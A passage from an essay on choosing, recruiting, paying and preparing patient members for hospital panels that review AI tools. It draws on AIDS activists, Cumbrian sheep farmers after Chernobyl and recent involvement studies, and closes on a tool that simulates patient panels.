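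Researchers could hardly have discovered this from the trial data, since it came from the patients who had lied. The activists asked for broader entry rules, more varied participants and permission to take other medicines during a trial, and won changes on all three.

The activists were right about what patients were doing, but it is less clear whether they were right about how to design trials. Epstein describes no test that compared strict trials with looser ones. The activists succeeded partly because some established researchers already agreed with them. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein of Yale had contrasted "fastidious" trials with "pragmatic" ones, which accept the messiness of ordinary practice. Two demonstrations of more than 1,000 people each also helped. Later, when no quick cure had appeared, some leading activists moved back towards stricter trials because they wanted firmer data.

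The farmers' case comes closer to a test. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the British uplands. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the worst-affected areas for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, restrictions affected about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) drew on interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria. The government's scientists had expected contamination to fall quickly because their model was based on clay soils, which hold caesium where plants cannot reach it. In the acid peat of the hills, plants kept absorbing caesium, so the sheep that grazed on them kept ingesting it.

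The farmers knew about sheep, though not about this chemistry. The scientists spread different amounts of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on several plots and fenced sheep in on each to see whether it would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep, which are used to roaming, would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given. Scientists also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass. Every farmer knew there was very little of it, and one said the valley would be "reduced to a desert in days".

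The farmers' warning about fences is the best evidence in either case because it was a prediction that came true. However, Wynne relied largely on interviews with the farmers, who had some reason to remember the episode in their own favour.

The farmers' experience was less useful for judging where the caesium had come from. Many blamed the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, because the restricted area surrounded it and the authorities had concealed the extent of a fire there in 1957. Scientists insisted that the mix of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. They later accepted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources that included weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had good reason to doubt the official certainty, but they could not work out from raising sheep which reactor had contaminated a hillside.

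### Doing the work and discussing it

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction, since a layperson is by definition not an expert. They call the Cumbrian farmers experience-based experts, meaning specialists without certificates. Experience is necessary for this kind of expertise but not sufficient. Someone who has spent many mornings lying in bed is not an expert at it, because anybody could do it just as well on the first attempt.

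Collins and Evans distinguish two levels of expertise in a field. People with contributory expertise can do the work, or at least add something to it, while people with interactional expertise can discuss it competently with those who do it. For example, a sociologist who spends years among physicists may learn to ask them good questions without being able to run an experiment.

The Cumbrian sheep farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep but could not discuss radiation science in the scientists' terms. Collins and Evans argue that this need not have mattered, because two groups can combine what they know as long as one of them learns to understand the other and takes responsibility for combining the knowledge properly. In Cumbria this should have been the scientists. If the scientists were unwilling, an intermediary who understood both sides could have put the farmers'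 case for them.

The AIDS activists taught themselves the scientists' language. Mark Harrington, who had been writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and his list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other activists. Brenda Lein took home a stack of papers about a foot high and read it about ten times before it began to make sense. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers contained mistakes he would have punished a medical student for, but he later considered Harrington an important contributor.

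Few patients can give a hospital panel a great deal of time, and most do not need to. Lived-experience expertise is knowledge that comes from living with a condition, its care or its social consequences, and that bears on a judgement the panel must make. A member who knows why patients on a ward stop pressing the call bell can help review an alert without being able to calculate its predictive value. But someone on the staff has to understand the point well enough to turn it into a question for the data team, and it is fairer to expect this of a paid employee than of every patient. Members still need some training to tell whether the data team's reply answers their question.

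### When experience misleads and when listeners do

The best-known objection to treating patients as experts comes from *Belief, knowledge and expertise*, a 2003 article by the medical sociologist Lindsay Prior. He accepted that patients know their own lives and circumstances in detail, but argued that it is hard to learn from one person's illness what causes a disease or how it usually develops, and that patients can be plainly wrong about both. Wilcox (2010) explains that Prior preferred to speak of "illness experience" because he thought such knowledge too individual to count as expertise.

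A further difficulty is that members may misremember events. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to draw on lived experience throughout the design of AI systems, but describes it as retrospective and emotional, and acknowledges that critics find it lacking in rigour. Suppose a member of the panel on the deterioration alert remembers waiting two hours for a nurse, and the call-bell log shows 40 minutes. She may be wrong about the time, but she can still tell the panel that she had felt ill since the afternoon and had not liked to ring, which no log would record.

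Prior's objection is strongest against general claims. If this member adds that the alert will miss other people like her, she is making a prediction that the data team should test on the hospital's records.

The most important reply comes from philosophers who study epistemic injustice, a term Miranda Fricker introduced for wrongs done to people as knowers. *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes two forms. In testimonial injustice, listeners believe a speaker less than they should because they are prejudiced against people like the speaker. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to explain what is happening to them because their society has no concept for it, as women did before sexual harassment had a name. In 2014 Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd applied these ideas to health care, arguing that clinicians may dismiss ill people as too emotional or confused to be reliable.

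Epstein describes an example of this without using the term. Lein came to meetings with a mohawk, seven earrings in one ear and a ratty old jacket, and researchers took her for a street activist who knew nothing. Once she showed that she knew the science, they began to address her concerns, sometimes reluctantly. An activist who was just as well informed but didn't know the scientific vocabulary would probably have had a harder time.

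Fricker's argument does not refute Prior, because people can be unfairly disbelieved and still be mistaken. Anthony Fauci, who led the institute responsible for the trials, called some activists brilliant and said others had "no idea what the hell they're talking about". Fricker's argument undermines the habit of guessing from someone's clothes or accent whether they are well informed. It also applies to the comparison with clinicians, whose experience is partial too. Pillai, Griffin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Community-Based Natural Language Processing (CBNLP)* that an oncologist who has never had cancer knows what it feels like only from what patients have said.

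A panel can accept both arguments if it checks important claims the same way, whoever makes them. The scientists in Cumbria could have penned a few sheep for a fortnight before designing the whole experiment around fences. A panel that politely agrees with everything a patient member says is not taking her seriously either, since it would question a cardiologist who made a similar claim.

### Knowing something and having a right to a say

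So far, the case for a seat on the panel has rested on what a person knows. People may also deserve a say because a decision will affect them, even if they know nothing that would improve it.

Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to separate an owner's right to a say from expertise. Suppose that just before the Chernobyl accident, London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms as a weekend resort and kept the farmers on as managers. As owners of the sheep, the financiers would have a right to a say, but they would still know nothing about sheep, and the scientists would have needed the farmers' advice just as much. As a practical test, Collins and Evans add that an owner can send a solicitor to a meeting or express a preference in a vote or survey, but nobody can send a substitute to exercise a skill, because an expert has to respond to whatever comes up.

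A hospital that applies this test to its deterioration alert will look for different people to represent patients and to contribute knowledge. The alert affects everyone the hospital admits, including unconscious patients who cannot sit on a panel. They need a representative, perhaps someone whom a patient council has elected and can replace. The representative does not need to have been seriously ill. For knowledge, the hospital might want a man who got steadily worse on a ward for six hours while his chart looked normal. It does not matter that nobody elected him, or that he has since moved to another city and will never be a patient at the hospital again.

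Different grounds for expertise also qualify a member to answer different questions. If the man says that nurses are likely to overlook alerts during shift changes, staff can check whether he is right. Whether a missed patient is worse than a false alarm depends on what people value, and his illness does not entitle him to answer for everyone else. Pillai and colleagues note that patients may care more about specificity where researchers care more about sensitivity. To find out whether this is true of its own patients, the hospital needs a survey or people who can speak for many patients.

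Confusing the roles of expert and representative is unfair to members, who may have to answer for people they have never met. One AIDS activist later told an interviewer, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. They understood the trials very well, but this did not qualify them to say what women or people who injected drugs wanted from a trial.

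In a 2003 reply to Collins and Evans, Wynne argued that their separation was too sharp. Somebody has to decide what the question is before experts can answer it, and he thought the public had a claim to take part in that decision. In the invented test, the data team made a seemingly technical choice to count only deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care as "getting worse", which excludes a patient who spent a terrifying night short of breath and then recovered. The distinction is still useful for choosing members, but Wynne's point means that representatives should see the definitions behind a test as well as its results.

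### Six criteria

Hospitals do not always select patient members for what they know as patients. *Evaluation of the Implementation and Contribution of Patient Partners* describes a hospital where 14 people, all already volunteers there, applied for two patient places on the steering committee, which does not specialise in AI. The chief executive and the quality director interviewed three of them. They looked for people who had served on the hospital's committees, spoke easily in a strategic setting, had dealt with strategic issues at work and had enough time. None of these criteria concerns what the applicants had learned from their care. Ease in meetings is useful on a committee that discusses budgets, but some directors later found some of the patients' remarks too academic, or too far from the role they expected a patient to play.

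The arguments so far suggest six things to look for on a panel that reviews AI.

1. **Experience of the condition.** The member has had the problem that the tool is meant to detect, or has cared for someone who had it. This matters most when the tool depends on how people feel, speak or behave. Pillai and colleagues give the example of software that looks for depression in patients' emails, since people from different cultures may express depression differently. It matters little for software that schedules operating theatres.
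2. **Experience of the care pathway.** A pathway is the series of steps through which a patient receives care, and the member should know the part that the tool will enter. For the deterioration alert, a recent night on a short-staffed ward is worth more than any particular diagnosis. A stay 15 years ago may be worth very little, because the routines will have changed.
3. **Experience of being misjudged by similar systems.** A triage score may have sent the member to the back of a queue, or an automated telephone line may have failed to understand her. People often learn where a measurement is weak by having someone measure them. One Cumbrian farmer watched an official test his sheep for radiation and fail 13 or 14 of them, then test those again and fail only three. Such experience can also lead people to expect every system to fail, so the panel should not consist entirely of members who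 have it.
4. **Knowledge of others' experience.** This is the best answer to Prior's worry about the single case. A patient advocate, who speaks or works for other patients, may have heard hundreds of accounts. A simple test is to ask candidates to describe someone with the same condition whose experience was unlike their own.
5. **Accountability to a group.** Somebody other than the hospital chose the member, hears back from her and can replace her. Belonging to a group is not enough. A Somali woman whom the hospital has picked by itself may know a great deal about how Somali patients fare there, but no one has authorised her to agree to anything for them.
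6. **Independence.** The member does not gain or lose if the hospital adopts the tool, and can criticise it without fear. Money is the obvious threat, but a patient may also hesitate to contradict the consultant who treats her.

Hardly anyone will meet all six criteria, and the hospital should not look for someone who does. A member chosen for her knowledge needs direct experience of the condition, the pathway or similar systems. A member who represents others must be accountable to them, and anyone with a vote should be independent. The panel as a whole can then cover what each member lacks. The criteria are a guide to thinking about a seat, not a scoring system, and there is no good evidence yet that panels chosen this way review AI any better.

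### Hard cases

A hospital considering a retired computer scientist with heart failure for its panel should ask what she learned from her illness. She is an attractive candidate because staff would not have to explain much to her, but the panel already has people who understand software. Collins and Evans hold that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism, so a career spent on payroll databases would not make her a good judge of clinical prediction models.

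Technical skill combined with experience as a patient can be valuable. Andrea Downing, who carries a genetic mutation that gave her up to an 87% chance of breast cancer, had worked in Silicon Valley. In 2018, after the news that Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, she examined the site and found ways outsiders could infiltrate patients' support groups. She had the skill to find the weakness, but she looked for it because she relied on such groups herself. Downing told the podcast Tradeoffs that she "can't represent everybody" when she is the only patient in the room. A computer scientist who is also a patient can therefore hold a patient seat, as long as the panel has other patient members.

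A caregiver may be able to tell the panel what a confused patient was like before he came into hospital, which he can't do himself. She also has her own experience of the care pathway from sitting by the bed and fetching the nurse. But she doesn't have his illness herself, and her interests may differ from his. A camera that lets her sleep at night may make him feel like a prisoner in his own home. If people with the condition are able to take part, caregivers should serve alongside them rather than replace them.

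A hospital can judge an advocate's independence more easily if it knows which companies fund her charity. If a third of the charity's income comes from the company that sells the alert, she still knows her members just as well, but nobody could be sure that she would feel free to oppose the product. She could then give evidence to the panel and leave before it votes. If the money comes from a drug company with no interest in the alert, declaring it under the panel's conflict-of-interest rules may be enough. Excluding every charity with corporate donors would be a mistake, because the hospital might be left with patients who can speak only for themselves.

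A nurse who has survived sepsis at the hospital where she works has experienced an alert as both a clinician and a patient. But as a patient she knew which words would bring a doctor to her bed, and her colleagues had every reason to believe her. She also depends on the hospital for her salary. It would be better to seat her as a clinician and encourage her to draw on her illness. Epstein quotes a gay researcher who resented the activists' claim to represent the gay community, because the researcher belonged to it too. That was a reasonable complaint about representation. But belonging to the community does not give someone the experience of a patient excluded by trial rules, just as a nurse's illness does not give her the experience of a patient with no friends on the staff.

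It is hard to know what to do about a member who, after five years, thinks like the staff. Some AIDS activists accused others of losing touch with the people they represented and being taken in by the prestige of science. Epstein found little or no evidence that researchers had co-opted the activists in any fundamental sense. People who study a subject for years should change their minds about some of it, and a patient member who now accepts that no alert can catch everyone may have come to understand the figures.

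The hospital can ask a long-serving member when she last disagreed with staff, when she last used the service and whom she consults between meetings. If she has not been a patient for years and talks mainly to managers, most of what she knows now is how the hospital runs. One director at the Montréal hospital worried about patients taking on an administrative role in this way. That hospital later introduced a renewal policy with three-year terms and an overlap between outgoing and incoming members. After five years, a member has usually gained considerable interactional expertise. She could give up her seat to someone with more recent experience and use that expertise to help new members follow the discussion.

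### Advisers and research participants

*Listening before Asking* (Lai, Beaton and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on technology for people with dementia who live at home. The project covers systems that monitor daily routines, notify a caregiver of anything unusual and remind the person to do things such as taking a pill. Two advisers, each with long experience of caring for a relative with dementia, met the researcher monthly for over a year. The researcher then interviewed ten other caregivers and one person with dementia.

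The interviewees were research participants who answered questions about their own lives, usually for about an hour. The advisers helped decide what to ask by reviewing the draft questions, proposing new ones and warning where the wording might cause distress. They drew on their own lives and on what they had heard from other caregivers. A participant may also tell a researcher that a question is the wrong one, but the study relies on advisers to do so.

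A reminder system needs to know whether the person has done the task, but the advisers warned that asking can turn into a memory test. One adviser gave the example of a question about the colour of the pill. Engineers might easily underestimate this problem. In the later interviews, caregivers independently described the same difficulty. Some had stopped asking and looked for signs such as a wet towel in the hamper or a warm microwave.

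Two advisers' experience matched that of others, which is a useful but not strict check on the advisers' knowledge. The advisers had helped to shape the interviews, and the researcher who judged how well the answers matched had spent a year listening to them. Two of the paper's four authors are also affiliated with the dementia programme that supplied the advisers.

A hospital has different obligations to research participants and panel members. Participants need to give informed consent, and an ethics committee normally has to approve the study. Panel members need access to the evidence and a chance to challenge how staff interpret it. Panel members can easily become research participants too. Lai and colleagues transcribed every meeting with the advisers and later analysed the transcripts, so the advisers' words became research data as well as advice. A hospital that wants to study its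 own panel should ask the members first and let them refuse without losing their seats.

### Choosing members for a home monitor

Suppose a hospital's memory clinic wants to offer patients a monitor of this kind. Sensors would record when someone gets up, uses the kitchen and goes to bed, and software would message a relative when the usual pattern changed. The clinic could fill in the six criteria as follows.

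| Criterion | What to look for | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | A person with early dementia who can say what being monitored is like | A relative's description of it, if someone with dementia can take part |
| The care pathway | A caregiver who has had to decide at a distance whether something was wrong | Caring for a parent who was already in a nursing home |
| Misjudgement by similar systems | Someone whose fall alarm or reminder device raised repeated false alarms, or missed a real emergency | A general dislike of technology |
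| Others' experience | Someone who runs a support group and knows people who live alone as well as couples | Having attended one meeting |
| Accountability | A delegate whom a dementia association chose and can replace | Membership of the association |
| Independence | No payment from the manufacturer, and no worry that criticism will affect a relative's place at the clinic | A signed declaration that nobody has checked |

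Three or four people could cover this list. The clinic should start with the person who has dementia, even though it would probably find the caregivers first, as Lai and colleagues did, because they are easier to reach and interview. The sensors will monitor her, and she may object to something that every caregiver on the panel would welcome. Her condition will also progress, so the clinic should ask early whom she would trust to speak for her later. That person could represent her interests but would lack her firsthand knowledge.

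## Recruiting, paying and preparing members

After a memory clinic lists the people it wants, it still has to find them, and they have to be able to come. Much of what keeps patients off panels has little to do with AI. Thompson, Bartle and colleagues (2025), in *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research*, evaluated how patients were involved in AI-Multiply, a large British project that uses AI and health records to study how people come to have several long-term conditions and take many medicines. Many of the members' complaints, such as too little time for discussion, were about problems that guidance on patient involvement had covered for years.

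### Finding people beyond the usual volunteers

Organisers tend to start with people they already know. In *Patient and public involvement to build trust in artificial intelligence*, Banerjee, Alsop and colleagues (2022) describe how they advertised through long-standing local involvement groups in Cambridge for advisers on research into severe mental illness. Nine people applied, and a member of staff met each one to explain the work. Five joined fully and a sixth advised from a distance. Existing groups are convenient, but they tend to draw on the same narrow range of people.

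AI-Multiply tried two ways of recruiting. Its Newcastle team recruited 30 people from across the UK through existing networks, and most of them had helped with research before. In Tower Hamlets, a poor and ethnically diverse part of East London, AI-Multiply worked through a local health charity, Social Action for Health. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* (Remfry, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the work there.

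The charity invited 22 people from its English classes, parenting groups and men's mental health groups. All had several long-term conditions, and none had advised researchers before. They were aged from 29 to over 70, and 68% identified as Bengali. Six spoke no English, and 13 spoke it as an additional language. In July 2023 they came to six two-hour workshops led by an artist, a doctoral student in data science, the charity's staff and an interpreter. They marked where they felt ill and well on outlines of a body, made collages about their medicines and worked in clay. In the fifth workshop they tried DALL-E 2, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. In the sixth, the researchers hung the group's research priorities on a drawing of a tree, and participants could add, change or remove them.

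The participants wanted research on what happens to people who miss annual check-ups, and on how poor housing affects health. They also asked whether AI could predict periods of good health instead of illness. Nobody dropped out. The charity had kept in touch by phone and WhatsApp and did not make people fill in the usual reimbursement forms. One woman said that without the interpreter she "would have left the session on the first day".

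The project had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the art, the interpreter, the supermarket vouchers or the charity's phone calls kept people coming. The researchers expected to use some of the priorities, but they did not report changing a model as a result. The funder had already set the subject, and the available data left out local pharmacies, which participants considered important. The group never judged a finished tool, so its success does not show that the same people would want to sit on a hospital panel or would have much influence there.

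Researchers in Canada had built two models that predict type 2 diabetes and its complications, and planned to use them in Peel, a diverse region of Ontario. Few patients or community organisations came to the project's first public meeting. To recruit more of both for the next one, in May 2024, the researchers approached local organisations and asked a hospital's patient and family partners to take part. Six people were interested, and the researchers held three online briefings at different times to suit them.

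*Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health* (Abejirinde, Itanyi and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 90-minute workshop that followed. Of the 30 people who attended, six were patients or caregivers and two came from community organisations. The other 22 were project team members (12), health care providers and public health leaders (seven) and funder representatives (three). Participants first wrote their ideas in silence, a technique meant to stop confident speakers from dominating. They then ranked principles for community engagement that the researchers had taken from six earlier papers. They ranked trust first, followed by equity, accountability, transparency, codesign and value alignment.

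Only 23 people took part in the ranking, and at least 15 of them were professionals, so the result cannot show what patients in Peel care about most. The researchers acknowledge that eight patients and community representatives could not represent the region, and that patients had no part in choosing the problem or building the models. They saw no sign that professionals dominated the discussion, but they ran the meeting themselves. The participants' most useful advice on recruitment was to work with community health ambassadors, local people who already do health promotion among groups that hospitals find hard to reach.

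A hospital that relies on a charity to find members should pay the charity for its time. An involvement policy, *Rewards recognition policy*, cites a guide that recommends at least £100 an hour for charities and community groups that give researchers access to their members. The hospital should also set the number of patient and community seats before it invites anyone else. Otherwise staff, who can attend during working hours, will fill the panel.

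### Illness, caring duties and access

In *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement for the responsible integration*, Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues (2025) write that very ill patients and hard-pressed caregivers may have the most relevant experience but be the least able to contribute it. They had worked with patients in Montréal on MARVIN, a chatbot for people with HIV. To make participation easier, they let people attend in person or online, prepared bilingual materials, explained the subject before each session and formed smaller working groups. A checklist covered captions and access to devices. Women were still underrepresented in early tests. The researchers suspect that recruiting through clinics and requiring people to use Facebook Messenger contributed to this. They did not compare their methods, so it is unclear which helped.

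A panel can plan for illness by having more members than it needs at any one meeting. If it has twelve members and four review each tool, someone who is unwell can swap with another member. AI-Multiply had two patients take turns at its technical meetings and brief each other between meetings, and this arrangement lasted. Caregivers may need the hospital to pay for someone to sit with their relative. A person with dementia may prefer two short meetings to one long one, and the clinic should ask which she prefers before it sets the date.

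Members who cannot easily read translated documents need them explained aloud. Many participants in Tower Hamlets were still learning to read, so the team explained its consent forms aloud as well as providing them in Bengali. They valued having the same interpreter every time. An interpreter on a review panel also needs the report in advance, because terms such as "calibration" are hard to translate. Meetings with an interpreter take longer, so the chair should put fewer items on the agenda.

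Technology can make it harder or easier for members to take part. Some people in Tower Hamlets disliked using a laptop even with help, and Remfry and colleagues would consider activities without computers next time. In *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* (2026), Lammons, Wallis and colleagues are generally wary of generative AI in patient involvement, but they welcome its ability to translate, write captions and describe images almost instantly. They advise asking for everyone's consent before bringing such a tool into a meeting. A hospital should also let the member who depends on the captions decide whether they are good enough.

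### Pay and benefits

The Medical Research Council, a British public funder, pays £27.50 an hour for short activities that need little preparation, £82.50 for half a day and £165 for a full day, according to the MRC's *Guidance on payment for public partners*. It adds £5 per online meeting for internet costs. Such rates can go unchanged for years. Centre for Care, a research centre, raised its own payments when those of the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a larger funder, had not changed since 2009, according to the centre's *Why we updated our co-production payment rates and what it means* (2026). NIHR then raised its rates by 10% in December 2025, although British prices had risen by far more since 2009, and promised to review them every three years, according to UCLH BRC's *NIHR increases payment rates for public involvement in research*.

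Payment can cause problems for members who receive state benefits. The MRC tells them to notify Jobcentre Plus, the government's benefits and employment service, of any paid or voluntary activity, and warns that they may need permission for paid work. MRC staff will write a letter for the Jobcentre on request. A hospital should do the same before a member's first meeting, because she may have to repay money or defend her claim if she learns of the rule later. It should also pay for independent benefits advice, since its own staff are unlikely to know the rules well enough.

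The payment policy of Britain's medicines and devices regulator lets contributors take part whether or not they claim payment (MHRA, 2026). This protects people who could lose benefits if they were paid, but it also means that the poorest members may work for nothing beside salaried staff. Vouchers, which the Tower Hamlets team used, avoid bank forms, but members should still check whether they count as income. The Canadian project paid for parking and transport and gave each patient and community representative a gift card for 150 Canadian dollars, a modest hourly rate for a full-day meeting.

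### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

The researchers on these projects were developing their own models or chatbots, and none described negotiating with an outside vendor over what patients could see. A hospital panel will often have to do this. The company that sells the deterioration alert may regard its test results, price and even its list of known faults as trade secrets, and may ask everyone who sees them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A retired bus driver on the panel, who can't rely on the hospital's lawyers as staff can, could be frightened into silence by the threat of damages.

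It would be fairer for the hospital to sign the vendor's agreement itself and ask members for a shorter promise, in plain language, to keep particular documents confidential. The promise should say when it ends and leave members free to describe their own care, report a danger to patients, and publish the panel's recommendation with its reasons. Interpreters and anyone else who helps a member read the papers will need to make the same promise.

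A member who answers to an organisation cannot consult it about confidential evidence. The hospital can ask the vendor for a summary that she may circulate, including the results for each patient group. If the vendor refuses, the panel should record the refusal and take it into account. The best time to negotiate this is before the hospital signs the contract, when the vendor still wants its business.

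Participants in the Canadian workshop wanted the different parties to declare their conflicts of interest, which would include the clinician who championed the alert and the data scientist who hopes to publish a paper on it. A panel that reviews twelve tools a year may deal with twelve companies, so the chair should ask about conflicts at the start of each review, not only when members join. Anyone with a financial interest should leave before the vote.

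Under its *Policy for payments arising from the involvement of the public*, the Health Research Authority, which oversees research in the NHS, does not allow people to claim payment from two organisations for the same piece of work. A hospital could adopt the same rule and state that it covers payments from vendors. The hospital's own fees can also influence members, because someone who relies on the money may hesitate to annoy the manager who renews her place. A fixed term is therefore safer than annual renewal at the manager's discretion.

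### How much AI a member needs to learn

AI-Multiply began with workshops on AI, data science and the members' role. Members liked the workshops, and one said they had understood very little beforehand. But members' confidence still varied widely, and another said they held back because others in the group were so well informed. Training can therefore leave some people feeling less qualified to speak, especially if the organisers teach everyone together and only the experts ask questions.

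In Cambridge, Banerjee and colleagues began by teaching members the equation of a straight line, *y* = *ax* + *b*, in which the computer estimates *a* and *b* from data and uses *x* to predict *y*. Once members understood this, the researchers moved on to confidence intervals and more complex models. They recommend free programs that let people train a small AI model in a web browser, and they used a facial recognition tool to show how a model can fail on people missing from its training data. Participants in Tower Hamlets learned something similar without equations. DALL-E 2 mostly gave them images of white people in Western styles, and when one person asked for a picture in the style of Shahabuddin, a famous Bangladeshi artist, the result looked nothing like his work. This surprised many of them because they had thought of AI as highly accurate.

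Panel members need this second kind of lesson more than the first. They need to understand what a false alarm is, why moving the threshold changes the number of missed patients, and how an average can hide a group for whom the tool works badly. They do not need to know how the model computes its score. None of these projects tested how much teaching is enough, but eight hours would allow four for reading test results, two for where the data come from and what they leave out, and two for practising on a tool the hospital has already reviewed.

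Patients' most valuable contributions may not come from training. One of the Cambridge advisers suggested studying whether the kidneys of people with bipolar disorder recover after they stop taking lithium, which can damage them. The adviser warned that some patients skip the drug for long periods and take it only in the days before a blood test, so that the test finds lithium. The researchers had not realised this, and a statistics course would not have taught it to the adviser. They adjusted their analysis, but the first results were inconclusive, so the effect of the adjustment is unknown.

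Training starts to replace members' outside view when it teaches them to leave out what the institution finds inconvenient. Early in AI-Multiply, patients wanted AI to predict quality of life, independence and periods of wellness, while the researchers were thinking of hospital readmission and death, partly because health records contain them. To manage the patients' disappointment, the team used a traffic-light system to show which of their ideas the data could support. Thompson and colleagues found that tensions eased as members came to understand the data. Explaining the data's limits was honest and made the work easier. But a member who stops asking about independence because it is not in the records has adopted the researchers' limits, even though the records still omit what she cares about.

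A panel can reduce this risk by asking members to write down what worries them about a tool before anyone presents it to them. Staff should keep a list of the ideas that can't be pursued with the existing data, and tell the hospital what else it would need to collect. For the alert, that might mean asking patients the next morning whether they had felt unsafe in the night.

AI-Multiply also included patients in data engineering meetings, which some researchers resisted because they feared interruptions. The project's involvement lead chose two experienced members, one who knew about AI and one who was familiar with data. The researchers adapted, and later invited both to comment on papers and help shape grant applications. This shows that patients can be useful in highly technical meetings, but because these two already had relevant knowledge, it does not show that a newcomer could do the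 same. A hospital that always picks such people will have an easier time, though it may hear little that its own staff would not have said.

### Keeping members

The Newcastle group shrank over time. To find out how members felt about the work, Thompson and colleagues combined surveys in which members rated their involvement from 1 to 10, feedback forms, and logs of what each session had changed. The ratings were mostly good, but the written comments were less positive. One member found the hour-long sessions rushed, another had no chance to speak because somebody else talked too much, and several did not know what had happened to their suggestions. One asked the researchers to explain why they had rejected an idea, so that members could learn from it.

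The evaluation could not show why people left. Those who had left could not answer its surveys, some of which received as few as eight replies. The team had collected no formal data on members' backgrounds and had not yet interviewed the researchers. The evaluation also covered only the Newcastle group. Nobody dropped out of the Tower Hamlets workshops, but those lasted a month, so the two groups cannot be fairly compared. Thompson and colleagues leave open whether the involvement improved the research.

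The hospital can respond to these complaints inexpensively by sending papers a week early, planning for three hours instead of one, and replying in writing to each suggestion, including those it turns down. Members who dislike speaking in a group can send comments by email. The University of Oxford's *Public contributor payment policy* (2025) gives each contributor a named member of staff for day-to-day support and requires a record, before work begins, of what the work involves and what the department will pay. Organising all this takes a good deal of someone's time. In AI-Multiply, the organising grew until six patients and a researcher had joined the team that ran it. Banerjee and colleagues relied on a dedicated manager who was also a nurse, and suggest that several projects could share such a manager.

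### A yearly budget

Suppose a British hospital wants a panel of twelve patient and community members to review twelve tools a year. Each member has eight hours of training, which makes 96 hours. Four members attend a three-hour meeting for each tool, which adds 144 hours, and all twelve spend half an hour reading each report, which adds 72. The total is 312 hours, an average of 26 per member.

At £27.50 an hour, the members' time costs £8,580. This assumes that the hospital pays separately for reading. ARC East of England, a regional research partnership, pays separately for agreed preparation, while the MRC's half-day rate covers both a meeting and the preparation for it. The table adds the other costs. The rates for members and the charity come from published policies. The other figures are assumptions that a hospital should replace with local prices.

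| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Members' time | 312 hours at £27.50 | £8,580 |
| Facilitator | 7.5 hours a week for 46 weeks at £35 an hour | £12,075 |
| Charity that helps to find and support members | 20 hours at £100 | £2,000 |
| Interpreter for one member | 26 hours at £45 | £1,170 |
| Live captions for one member | 20 hours at £75 | £1,500 |
| Replacement care for three members | 60 hours at £20 | £1,200 |
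| Travel | 72 return journeys at £15 | £1,080 |
| **Total** | | **£27,605** |

This budget comes to about £2,300 per tool, and less than a third of it goes to the members. The facilitator's time is the largest cost and the easiest to leave out, because a manager can promise to do the work alongside another job. If nobody has time to brief the interpreter or chase the data team for an answer, the members will achieve much less in their hours. The budget omits the time that clinicians, lawyers and data scientists spend on the reviews.

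A higher hourly rate would make little difference to the total. *Payment, recognition and reward policy* (2026), from the health policy research unit PIRU, sets hourly rates of £27.50 for training and £35 for meetings and reading. At those rates the members' time would cost £10,200, an increase of £1,620. The total depends more on reading time, which the plan sets at half an hour. ARC East of England allows two hours of preparation for a two-hour meeting of its inclusion forum. If all twelve members needed two hours for every report, the bill would rise by £5,940. The hospital could instead pay only the four reviewers to read the full report, for two hours each, which would cost £660 more than the original plan. The other eight could still choose to read it, and the hospital should pay them if they do.

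### Simulating patients with AI

A hospital that finds £27,605 too expensive may be tempted to use software that imitates patients. *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research* (Steele, Strachan and colleagues, 2026) describes Panelyze, a platform for researchers who want comments on a planned study. The researcher chooses characteristics such as age, ethnicity, disability and occupation, and a language model generates personas with those characteristics, each with a life story. The software compares the group with census figures and starts again if it differs by more than 10%. The researcher can then edit any persona, for example to include more people with a particular disability.

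Next, the researcher uploads the study proposal, and the model writes a discussion of 3,000 to 5,000 words between the personas, some sceptical and some supportive, led by a simulated chair. The platform uses this transcript to produce plain-English summaries and other materials for real patients. Another model scores the proposal from 0 to 100 against six British standards for public involvement, based on what the personas said.

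The published test used the plan for a heart trial with ten years of follow-up. The personas objected that working people would lose pay when they attended the clinic. They said the drug name clopidogrel was less familiar than aspirin, and one raised the concern that information on YouTube would not reach people without internet access. The plan scored 79 overall but only 68 for governance, because it had no patient advisory group. Steele and colleagues had used the platform on about ten proposals, but had permission to publish only this one. They report, without giving figures, that in early comparisons with real patients and facilitators, the two kinds of panel agreed on key issues and each raised topics the other had missed.

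Panelyze's developers present it as an addition to human panels. Andrew Steele, who created it, has had a heart transplant. NHS Golden Jubilee, the hospital where he volunteers, says in *AI potential to revolutionise patient involvement in research* (2025) that an earlier prototype gave feedback in minutes that usually takes weeks, and that professional coordinators rated this feedback as comparable to a human panel's. Steele and colleagues also argue that ordinary recruitment has a hidden bias towards people who are free during the day, whereas anyone can see and change the make-up of a simulated panel. This is a fair criticism of human panels, given how the Newcastle group was recruited.

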